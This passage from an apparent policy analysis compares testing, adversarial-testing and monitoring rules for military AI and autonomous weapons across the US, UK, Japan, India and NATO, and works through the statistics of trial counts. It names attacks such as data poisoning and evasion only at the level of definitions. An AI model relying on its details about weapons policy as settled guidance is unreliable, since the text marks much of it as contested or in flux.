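The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. If "in the loop" means that a person approves each target, the statement does not match the directive, which sets out how to approve autonomous weapons. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, when choosing the area, the time and the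 type of target. Testing is then even more important, because the commander has to rely on it to predict what the weapon will do.

The US Law of War Manual does not treat autonomy in a weapon as unlawful in itself. It places legal duties on people, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgements. Anyone who expects an autonomous weapon to cause excessive harm to civilians must refrain from using it. The manual suggests that precautions, such as monitoring the weapon in operation or using a timer to deactivate it, may become more important as autonomous functions grow more sophisticated. It contains no test procedure, so a commander has to get the facts needed to judge the expected harm from testers.

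### Manuals and guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the most specific duties. It covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day as its parent instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The department's testing office still listed the manual in March 2026 on its page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. The manual appears not to have been cancelled since, so it is probably still in force.

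The manual covers more than the directive does because it applies to any system containing AI that the department acquires, whether or not the system is a weapon. It therefore appears to cover the Maven Smart System, which seems to fall outside Directive 3000.09. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. The department promises to update the manual once test methods for them mature. NOTUS reports that US troops already use generative language models to help find likely targets. General rules on operational testing still apply to that software, but the special procedures for AI do not.

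Much of the manual concerns data. Developers use one set of examples to train the model and another to tune it. They share a third set with the testers so that both measure the model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves. It must share no examples with the others, and it should include unfamiliar cases and faulty inputs. Withholding this set is the best protection against developers adjusting the model to pass the test data, perhaps unintentionally.

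Test strategies must include accuracy, precision and recall. If a model labels 100 objects as tanks and 90 of them are tanks, its precision is 90 per cent. If there were 120 tanks in total, its recall is 75 per cent, because it missed 30. Low precision puts ambulances and farm vehicles at risk, while low recall leaves enemy tanks able to fight. The manual does not set a minimum for precision or recall. Testers decide how much evidence is enough, and a risk assessment helps determine how extensive the tests should be.

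The key requirement for adversarial testing is that live-fire tests "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples that developers use to train or test a model. In evasion, the attacker deceives the finished model, for instance with paint or a decoy. Interrogation means questioning a system to get information out of it. The manual defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which sounds more like routine analysis than an attack. Security specialists normally use the word for stealing a model or its training data, and testers should probably read it that way here.

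Tests of the model by itself "may include" adversarial attacks, so a programme can leave them out at that stage. Such tests are cheap and can cover thousands of altered images, whereas live trials cover far fewer cases but show whether another sensor or a crew member catches the error. Because only the live-fire tests are compulsory, some faults will probably be found late. The manual does not specify who should carry out the attacks or how much freedom they should have. For the procedures, it refers testers to other texts, including the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024).

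Testers need access to the model to do this work. The programme manager must make sure that they can obtain the training data and technical specifications. Whether the manufacturer has to provide these depends on the contract, and testers only help to inform its terms. If the programme signs the contract before consulting its testers, it may have to pay for access or do without.

The guidebooks are advisory. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in February, offers "consensus-based guidance" to government test teams. It says testers can no longer cover every case, partly because a small change in the input can alter a model's answer. The guidebook advises programmes to involve testers from the start and to write testable requirements. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof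 to show that part of a system will always stay within certain limits. It says ordinary software testing is sufficient for AI that follows written rules. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, which includes a section on Directive 3000.09.

Manual 5000.103, released in March 2026, covers cyber testing during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). Directive 3000.09 already requires repeated cyber tests to check that a weapon can survive attacks on its software and networks. Cyber tests are necessary but do not replace tests that try to fool the model, since an enemy can disguise a truck as a tank without breaking into any computer.

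The wording of the main texts shows which measures a programme can leave out:

| Measure | Text | Operative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic developmental and operational tests | Directive 3000.09 | "will go through" |
| Evasion, data poisoning and similar attacks in live-fire tests | Manual 5000.101 | "must" include |
| Adversarial attacks on the model by itself | Manual 5000.101 | "may include" |
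| Monitoring for changes that call for new tests | Directive 3000.09 | "will provide for" |
| A monitoring plan in the test strategy | Manual 5000.101 | "must" include |
| Timely detection of drift in the data | Manual 5000.101 | "must" enable |
| Early involvement of testers, formal methods | February 2025 guidebook | Advice only |

The rules therefore require monitoring. Under the manual, the programme manager must also set the criteria for new tests after fielding, and test organisations must support tools such as automatic alerts and a return to an earlier software version. No text sets a minimum for those criteria, so a programme could comply with a threshold so loose that it never triggers a test. Practice may also lag behind the rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of ten officials in a congressional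 watchdog's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI projects after deployment.

### The president's memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which binds the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Its main aim is to speed up AI adoption, partly by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It replaces President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, and DefenseScoop reports that it reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements.

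The memorandum also states that agencies "shall assure" that the designs of all AI technologies they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that they must carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This goes beyond Directive 3000.09, which requires AI to be robust only according to its design requirements. Taken literally, the definition would require evidence from outside the conditions the designers had in mind. But the memorandum does not set a level of performance, so it is hard to know when an agency has complied.

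The memo is also vague about adversarial testing and monitoring. It mentions red-teaming only as something that partnerships with AI companies "may include", and those partnerships are meant to secure the companies' technology. It defines controllability as "the ability to monitor" a system and correct it, which does not create a duty to do either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes the standard to mean that an AI system is tested before deployment, monitored while it runs and cut off if it goes wrong. That is a generous reading, but a sensible aim for the rules that will implement the memo. The article also warns that a standard's value depends on the means of verifying it.

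Two of the memorandum's orders could supply some of those means. Defense and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. If the services adopted them, test results for different weapons would be easier to compare. The methods may be classified, so the public might never see them. The memorandum also orders a plan for computing facilities, which should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

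Another clause requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which US forces depend "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The wording leaves some doubt about whether that condition applies to all four actions or only to modification. The clause followed a dispute over autonomous weapons between the department and Anthropic, which makes Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Trump told federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

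The limit on modifications helps testing, because if a manufacturer could quietly update a targeting model, troops might be using a version that nobody had tested. The drawback of the limit on disabling systems is that a company that discovered a dangerous fault could warn the government but could not switch the model off itself. Somebody in the department would need to receive the warning and have the authority to act on it.

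NSPM-11 required Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. No update appears to have been published by 4 December 2026, and the 2023 text seems to remain in force. The memorandum also requires a review every year, which CSIS notes puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

In a June letter to the department about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asks how the new text will prevent AI weapons and targeting recommendations from causing friendly-fire incidents (Gallego 2026). He warns that an enemy could trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and that an ally might then restrict US access to bases or airspace. If he is right, adversarial testing protects US alliances as well as troops and civilians. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS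 that he was less worried because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Soldiers do not want weapons that fail, but that incentive is weaker for errors that harm only civilians or that appear only when an enemy looks for them.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so the department could no longer change them on its own. According to NOTUS, the department would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Incident reports would be especially useful because they could show whether weapons that passed their tests also worked in the field. They would help most if the law also required the services to record the software version and the conditions, so that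 investigators could compare each incident with the tests.

The bill would also forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase comes from the directive, and the bill does not explain what human judgment requires. A later secretary could no longer delete the requirement, but could still interpret it loosely.

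The House Armed Services Committee's version leaves more to the department. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive and take many of the same issues into account, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House text would also extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called a "big change". The House version could therefore reach further than the Senate's by covering some decision-support systems that now fall outside the directive, depending on how the department wrote the revision.

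Congress has also ordered security rules for the AI that the department buys. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a framework for protecting these systems from cyber attack, and the department must add that framework to its purchasing rules. A first status report was due in mid-June 2026, according to *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. These rules could give testers better information about where a model came from and who could have altered it.

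The fiscal 2027 provisions were still unsettled in autumn 2026. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a joint text, and that Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, told reporters that he expected the policy bill and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time" (Defense Daily, *Kaine*). If Congress does not pass the policy bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, the bill will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

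## What other armed forces and alliances require

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936), is the most detailed published directive on military AI outside the United States. All the ministry's staff must apply it, from the first research on a system until its disposal. Japan has a shorter guideline that covers only research and development, India has a framework for assessing military AI, and NATO members share a set of principles.

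### The force and scope of JSP 936

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice. A cover note softens the compulsory requirements by describing the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. It recommends that teams that cannot yet comply understand the risk and plan how to comply. If the nature of the AI makes a requirement impossible to meet, the team may adapt the requirement, as long as it assesses and manages the added risk. JSP 936 is strictest about AI that is too unpredictable or complex for anyone to gather convincing evidence about it. The UK Ministry of Defence forbids its staff to adopt such AI if the uncertainty presents too much risk.

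JSP 936 covers more software than the US rules. Its examples include object recognition for surveillance, reinforcement learning in autonomous systems, large language models and tools that propose courses of action. It leaves out search engines, predictive text and low-risk office software. British teams must apply JSP 936 to reinforcement learning and generative AI, which the special test procedures in the US manual exclude.

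Decision-support systems, in which Britain is investing heavily, are also in scope. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence named 26 companies to develop decision-support software for its Asgard programme. The ministry also plans to spend £1.8 billion on a Digital Targeting Web, a network connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons. Software that ranks targets for this network will need the same kinds of evidence as the recognition model in a munition.

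### Who accepts the risk in Britain

Each of the ministry's main budget-holding organisations, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that every AI project in the organisation has proper assurance. UK Defence Journal reported in 2025 that all the major organisations had done so. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Each organisation's executive board must also send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

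Teams rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks, and the rating determines who must approve it:

- **Critical or severe:** the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers.
- **Major:** a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments.
- **Moderate or minor:** the budget-holding organisation, which may delegate the decision.

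The rating is based on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards are in place and work as intended. Suppose a loitering munition sometimes mistakes ambulances for armoured vehicles, but a supervising operator can call off the attack. The team may rate the risk as moderate because it assumes the operator will do so. If nobody has tested whether the operator can react in time, or at all under jamming, a fairly junior official could approve a weapon that ministers ought to have seen. The UK Ministry of Defence could prevent this by letting teams count a safeguard only after testing it.

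Britain's Ministry of Defence gives special attention to AI that contributes to "kinetic effects", which include strikes. However, teams apparently have to refer this AI to the ministry's central AI policy unit only if the risk is high enough to need a decision at the top of the department. A British autonomous weapon could therefore enter service without approval at that level, whereas US policy requires senior approval for any autonomous weapon intended to attack people, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the requirement.

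### British duties on testing

The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an AI component is designed to work. The approved domain is the part in which the component has performed acceptably, so it is close to the tested envelope. Developers must demonstrate the system across the whole domain, including its limits and realistic rare cases, and show that it behaves safely when it encounters something outside the domain. If the munition were built for desert use, testers would need to know whether it holds its fire over a snow-covered village or picks the nearest warm vehicle. Directive 3000.09 is narrower on this point because it ties robustness to the design requirements.

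JSP 936 requires each team to define its own performance targets, with no set pass mark, and to show that the system meets them with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI replaces a person or an older system, the team must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable, and it may aim to show that the new system is at least as good overall. That standard is sensible, but it depends on knowing how well the person or older system performed, and armies may have no reliable figure for, say, how often their own soldiers misidentify vehicles.

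Teams must keep separate data for training the model, testing it during development and a final check by a separate verification team. They "should" also collect the verification data separately where possible, but this is not compulsory. If all three sets come from the same summer exercise, the final check may miss the same weaknesses as the earlier tests. The US manual is stricter about what the testers' own data contains.

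When the military buys a civilian robot or drone, the team must identify how military conditions differ from those the maker designed for, and test for any loss of performance. After an update, tests must cover old behaviour as well as new. Users must take part in testing, including after retraining.

The UK Ministry of Defence must require suppliers to show they are competent to deliver AI dependable enough for its intended use. But JSP 936 only recommends considering access to data and algorithms when drawing up contracts. British testers could therefore lack that access once the contract is signed, as can happen to American testers.

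### Enemy interference and monitoring

JSP 936 requires a security analysis, which must cover data poisoning and misleading inputs that could cause the AI to give a wrong answer. The analysis should also cover the supply chain and the development environment. Developers must put suitable protections in place and report any remaining known vulnerabilities to the person who owns the risk. The directive does not require a red team, so a project team could do much of this work on paper.

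Two other provisions make it hard to defend assurance done only on paper. The UK Ministry of Defence requires assurance to cover behaviour outside the design conditions wherever the system can reasonably be expected to encounter such situations, and recognises that enemy action may cause them. Developers must also "demonstrate" an appropriate response to inputs outside the design conditions. Together, these provisions imply that a weapon likely to encounter decoys needs to be tested with them. Explicitly requiring a red team for high-risk weapons would be clearer and would settle who chooses the decoys.

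Once a system is fielded, staff must monitor both its surroundings and its performance, because either can change without the other. Snow may put a munition outside its approved conditions before anyone notices an error, and an enemy's new camouflage may cause errors in weather that testers covered thoroughly. JSP 936 requires monitoring at an "appropriate" rate but sets no specific interval.

It requires users to take a system out of use if the system behaves outside acceptable limits in operation, and not to use it again until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. If severe harm is occurring, they must halt deployment safely. Each team has to define performance targets beforehand, so it should have figures for judging a fielded system, but a team that sets loose targets will rarely have to withdraw anything.

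### Unpublished guidance and pressure for change

The second part of JSP 936, intended to contain the framework for rating ethical risks, is not available to the general public, according to the Centre for Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources* page. Outsiders can therefore see who has to approve a severe risk, but not how a team decides that a risk is severe. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon says reinforces the message that teams must manage AI risks continuously. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of implementing the directive's requirements. The ministry has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

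British policy on human control may change sooner. Since 2022 the ministry has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and engaging targets. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that ministers are re-examining this constraint and that some officials want human involvement made optional. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, indicated that machines might make targeting decisions in exceptional circumstances. One official, quoted in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

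Another minister, Luke Pollard, has defended the existing policy in Parliament. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, he said that humans must be involved in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets. MiGFlug's *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* claims that the government's 2026 investment plan already allows for weapons that strike without a person authorising each attack. MiGFlug is a weak source for such a large change, and no revised policy appears to have come out by early October 2026.

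If ministers made human approval of targets optional, testing would become more important, because an operator who approves each target can catch some of the model's mistakes. JSP 936 already requires each project to state where people exercise control and who is accountable, and to re-examine the form of control if the context of use changes. Each affected weapon's safeguards would therefore need to be reviewed, and those that had relied on an operator would probably need new tests.

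War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls for mandatory testing in Britain. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence policy, already makes testing compulsory within the ministry, but officials can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. The article also points out that British evaluators depend on trust and goodwill for access to American AI models. A duty to test is of limited use if the model's owner can refuse access.

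In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. War on the Rocks describes this access as offering crucial insight into modern warfare. Real combat data could make British tests much more realistic, but the data will reflect Ukrainian terrain, Russian vehicles and particular sensors. Under JSP 936, staff must record where the data came from, and the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that foreign data meet British policy.

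### Japan's guideline for research and development

The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) sorts projects by whether the AI's output influences any function with destructive capability in the larger system. If it does not, the project counts as low-risk and the office running it does most of the assessment itself. Every other project must pass a legal and policy review before it starts.

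Reviewers check that forces could use the proposed system in accordance with international and Japanese law, and that it is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement. If the proposal fails, the ministry cancels the project. If it passes, the ministry classes it as high-risk and subjects it to technical reviews at milestones such as project start, design approval, and the start of testing and operation.

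Japan's written rules are stricter than those of the United States because they rule out one kind of autonomous weapon, but the difference may be small in practice. Japanese reviewers look for "an appropriate level of human judgment" and a responsible chain of command, wording that resembles the US directive. A weapon that chooses its own targets within an area set by a commander might satisfy both countries, depending on how Japanese reviewers interpret "appropriate".

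The sorting rule could let some important software through with little scrutiny. A program that proposes targets to a staff officer but has no connection to a weapon might count as low-risk. It would then avoid the legal and technical reviews, even though its mistakes could lead to an attack. British teams would have to rate the ethical risk of the same program before deciding who could approve it.

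The technical reviewers are ministry staff who know AI, and they consult outside experts when necessary. They check whether the project uses several measures of performance, considers data that simulate operational conditions and has a mechanism to reduce the risk of serious failure. These checks cover the design and the test programme, and none has a required score. The Japan Times notes that having ministry officials screen the projects makes it hard to ensure objectivity. It adds that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much data companies disclose when their intellectual property is at stake.

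Adversarial testing appears mainly in an appendix, which lists tools projects could use, most of them from a US Defense Department collection. One of them, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, generates attacks on a model and calculates how often they succeed. Another detects drift by comparing a model's training data with the data it receives in use. The appendix offers both only as examples, so a project can pass its reviews without using either.

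The guideline from Japan's Ministry of Defense covers projects only until the end of research and development. It recommends trial use by military units, which then take over managing the risk once testing has reduced it to an acceptable level. It does not specify how units should monitor the AI after that, or which official accepts the remaining risk on their behalf. It leaves the detailed review procedures to other documents.

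It is also hard to say how binding the guideline is. The English version says that project staff "should comply" with it, but also that a project found ineligible will be cancelled. The ministry describes the English text as a provisional translation, so the word "should" is weak evidence that compliance is optional. It is safer to call the guideline advisory, although a project office would probably find it difficult to ignore a failed review.

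Japan may soon face pressure to move faster. In September 2026, Japan's Defense Ministry concluded from the US-Israeli war with Iran that its forces must keep pace with US military decision-making, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use*. The government plans to reflect this conclusion in its three main security documents by the end of the year. The guideline, including its policy on lethal autonomous weapons, is open to revision.

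### India's assessment framework

India launched its framework, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, on 17 October 2024. The Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, presented it with the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency. Vision IAS's *AI and Defence* (2024), a study guide, describes it as a risk-based assessment framework and lists five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

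In its own account, the agency emphasises the need for AI systems that are resilient to enemy attacks (DRDO, 2024). That is a good reason to test them against an adversary, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to do so. The principles also leave open who would judge a failed assessment and whether that person could stop a weapon from entering service.

India has bodies that could take on this work. Gowri (2026) describes a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency, which guide and support the adoption of AI across the three services. Gowri still proposes that India establish comprehensive regulatory mechanisms for AI in defence operations, which suggests that the 2024 framework was not sufficient. Because the existing bodies are meant to promote AI, it might be safer to give an independent tester the power to refuse a system.

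### NATO, Australia and France

NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. Such general principles can help allies agree on aims, but they do not specify how many trials a tester should run.

A certification standard would be more useful. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing one for responsible AI, with British support, when JSP 936 came out in November 2024. The standard could save work when one ally uses another's system, since the UK Ministry of Defence requires a check on foreign AI before British forces use it. But the certificate would have to state the software version and test conditions, or an ally might rely on results that do not apply to its own theatre.

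Australia's guide to legal reviews extends them into a weapon's service life, which gives the country's lawyers a reason to ask for test results after fielding. The guide does not specify what commanders should do with those results. An article on The Cove treats Australia's standard for commanders who use AI in targeting as undecided. It also notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

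Japan's Ministry of Defense summarises French policy as stressing human judgement and opposing the development of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The French armed forces ministry's ethics committee issued an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapon systems in 2021. Opposition to full autonomy limits what France will build, but it does not provide a test for the AI in a weapon that a person supervises. The Japanese ministry attributes the same opposition to Britain, though the 2026 debate has since made Britain's position less certain.

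### The four requirements compared

In the table, "binding" refers to duties within a ministry or its forces, and "absent" means that the named text contains no such duty. "Not checked" means that a rule may or may not exist. This applies to China's rules and to five national law-of-war manuals, though the manuals are unlikely to contain test procedures.

| Country or text | Testing before fielding | Adversarial testing | Monitoring after fielding | Who may accept the remaining risk |
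|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: JSP 936, Part 1 | Binding, but teams may adapt requirements they cannot meet | Security analysis binding; duty to use a red team absent | Binding; no fixed frequency | Binding; depends on the risk rating, up to the second permanent secretary or ministers |
| Japan: 2025 guideline | Advisory; technical reviews for high-risk projects | Advisory; example tools in an appendix | Absent; the guideline ends with development | Absent; review meetings decide only whether a project may proceed |
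| India: 2024 framework | Advisory; reliability and robustness are principles | Advisory aim of resilience; specific test duty not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| NATO: principles of responsible use | Not checked; certification standard in development in 2024 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Australia | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked, apart from legal reviews that continue in service | Not checked |
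| France | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| China | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Law-of-war manuals of Denmark, France, Germany, New Zealand and Norway | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

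## How much testing shows that a weapon is reliable

Neither the American standard of "sufficient confidence" nor its British counterpart specifies how many trials a weapon needs. Statisticians can calculate a number for ordinary tests, in which nobody is trying to make the weapon fail, but it can easily exceed the number of live trials a programme can afford.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers want to know how often a loitering munition mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle. They show it ambulances in n separate scenes and count a failure each time it treats one as a target. If p is the unknown chance of failure in one trial, the chance of success is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n.

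A weapon that fails often is unlikely to produce a long clean record. Testers can therefore work out which failure rate would produce such a record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution for p is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. Taking natural logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

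| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 (about 3,000) | 0.1% |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be much lower. A munition with no failures in 299 trials may never fail, or it may fail once in 150 encounters. The 95 per cent describes how trustworthy the method is. A weapon that failed 1 per cent of the time would get through 299 trials without a failure only about one time in 20.

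If the test allows one failure, the equation needs a second term for the n ways in which that failure could occur:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

For a bound of 1 per cent, allowing one failure raises the number of trials required from 299 to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. These longer tests are less likely to reject a good weapon. A munition with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the bound, has a 74 per cent chance of passing the 299-trial test with no failures allowed and a 92 per cent chance of passing the 473-trial test with one allowed.

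A programme could also keep repeating the shorter test until the munition passes. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, ten attempts give a 40 per cent chance of at least one run without a failure. Rules could prevent this by requiring testers to set the number of trials and the definition of a failure in advance, and to report every run.

Only trials in which the failure could occur count towards the total. Flying a munition 299 times over empty fields provides no evidence about whether it would attack an ambulance by mistake. Even an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate would allow about 1,000 failures among 100,000 munitions used in a large war.

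### Splitting the trials by condition

A limit on the failure rate calculated from all the trials together applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the army expects two kinds of weather, two kinds of terrain and two levels of clutter (objects that hide targets or resemble them). That makes eight combinations. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent in each one, testers need 299 trials without a failure per combination, or 2,392 in total. Adding day and night would double the total to 4,784.

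If testers instead spread 299 trials over the eight combinations, each gets about 37 trials, and the bound for each is about 7.8 per cent. A model that fails 5 per cent of the time among snowy, cluttered trees and never elsewhere would have a 15 per cent chance of passing without a failure. The overall bound would still be correct, since the average failure rate is about 0.6 per cent, but an army that spent the winter in those woods would see an average of one error in every 20 encounters.

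Testers can run fewer trials if they assume that weather, terrain and clutter affect the model separately. With 75 trials in each combination, 600 in all, and no failures, they would have 300 trials in snow and could claim an average failure rate in snow of at most 1 per cent. The upper bound for any single combination would be about 3.9 per cent. The assumption is risky for a trained model, which may fail only when two conditions occur together, such as when snow covers a vehicle parked under branches.

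It is usually more sensible to concentrate trials where forces expect to fight and where a mistake would harm the most civilians. Any combination of conditions that testers leave out is then outside the tested envelope.

### How war breaks the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions represent those of actual use, and that the software does not change, all of which are doubtful in war.

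Testers can easily treat trials as independent when they are not. A camera on a test flight may record 30 nearly identical images of the same ambulance. If the model gets all 30 right or all 30 wrong, then 300 images from ten such flights amount to ten trials, and a test with no errors gives an upper bound on the error rate of 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. In combat, munitions with the same software share the same weaknesses. If one mistakes an unfamiliar type of ambulance for a target, the others in the salvo probably will too, so errors may occur in clusters, which an average error rate does not show.

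The test conditions are harder to specify. Trials in clear weather can't put a limit on the failure rate in fog, however many are run. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that the US Air Force requested, calls it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. Callahan points out that a system for finding targets at sea needs different test scenarios from one for a dense city. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed.

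The formula assumes that the version being tested does not change. Strictly, then, test results apply only to that version, and the count restarts at zero after an update. Engineers may have good reasons to carry over some of the old evidence, but the formula itself does not justify doing so.

These problems nearly always make the real uncertainty larger than the calculated one. The formula is therefore more useful for refuting claims than for proving them. For example, 30 live trials without a failure cannot show that a weapon fails less than 1 per cent of the time, even if the trial conditions were perfect.

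The acceptable failure rate is a separate decision. The National Academies committee concluded that the right amount of testing depends on the context, including the urgency of the need, the risks and how predictable the system has to be. It added that users will compare the AI with whatever they had before, a standard that JSP 936 also allows.

### The Air Force experiment of 2021

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, said that an experimental target-recognition program had performed well with data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the program received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was about 25 per cent, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

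Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence. It estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent, and he called it "confidently wrong". Raising the confidence score required for a weapon to treat an object as a target offers little protection if wrong answers also get high scores. Testers should therefore count the errors and also compare the confidence scores with the actual results in each set of conditions.

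Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles, and they cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles as easily as a car company photographs pedestrians. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not establish the exact cause. He also did not say how many trials were run, so outsiders cannot calculate how precise the 25 per cent figure is.

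News articles still cite the case. In 2026, Air Force Times described the result as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One described an experiment with a different sensor feed, and nothing in Simpson's account suggests combat. The experiment is evidence of how suddenly a model can fail. It provides little evidence of how accurate current models are, because the Air Force does not appear to have published a later result for the same program.

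In 2022 the Air Force gave one of its test commanders the additional job of chief of AI testing. A year later the National Academies welcomed the appointment but found that the chief lacked the authority to make the necessary changes, and that the service still tested AI largely through improvised procedures.

### Maven's accuracy figures

In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, people identified objects in images correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Air Force Times reports that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. According to other accounts of the Bloomberg report, the figures are for recognising tanks, and Maven's rate in snow was about 30 per cent.

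Public accounts do not include the number of images or the software version. If Maven had identified 60 of 100 tanks, for example, its true rate could plausibly be between about 50 and 69 per cent. The drop to 30 per cent is large enough to matter even if the samples were small.

Snow was a known problem. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson, a journalist who has written a book about Maven, says its models were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. She says US staff gathered more satellite images, had companies retrain the models overnight, and used the long Russian column heading for Kyiv as training material. The models began to find things, but she gives no accuracy rate from before or after the retraining.

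An inaccurate model can still be useful if people check its output. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. But during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. By May 2022, US troops were regularly using Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 in one day.

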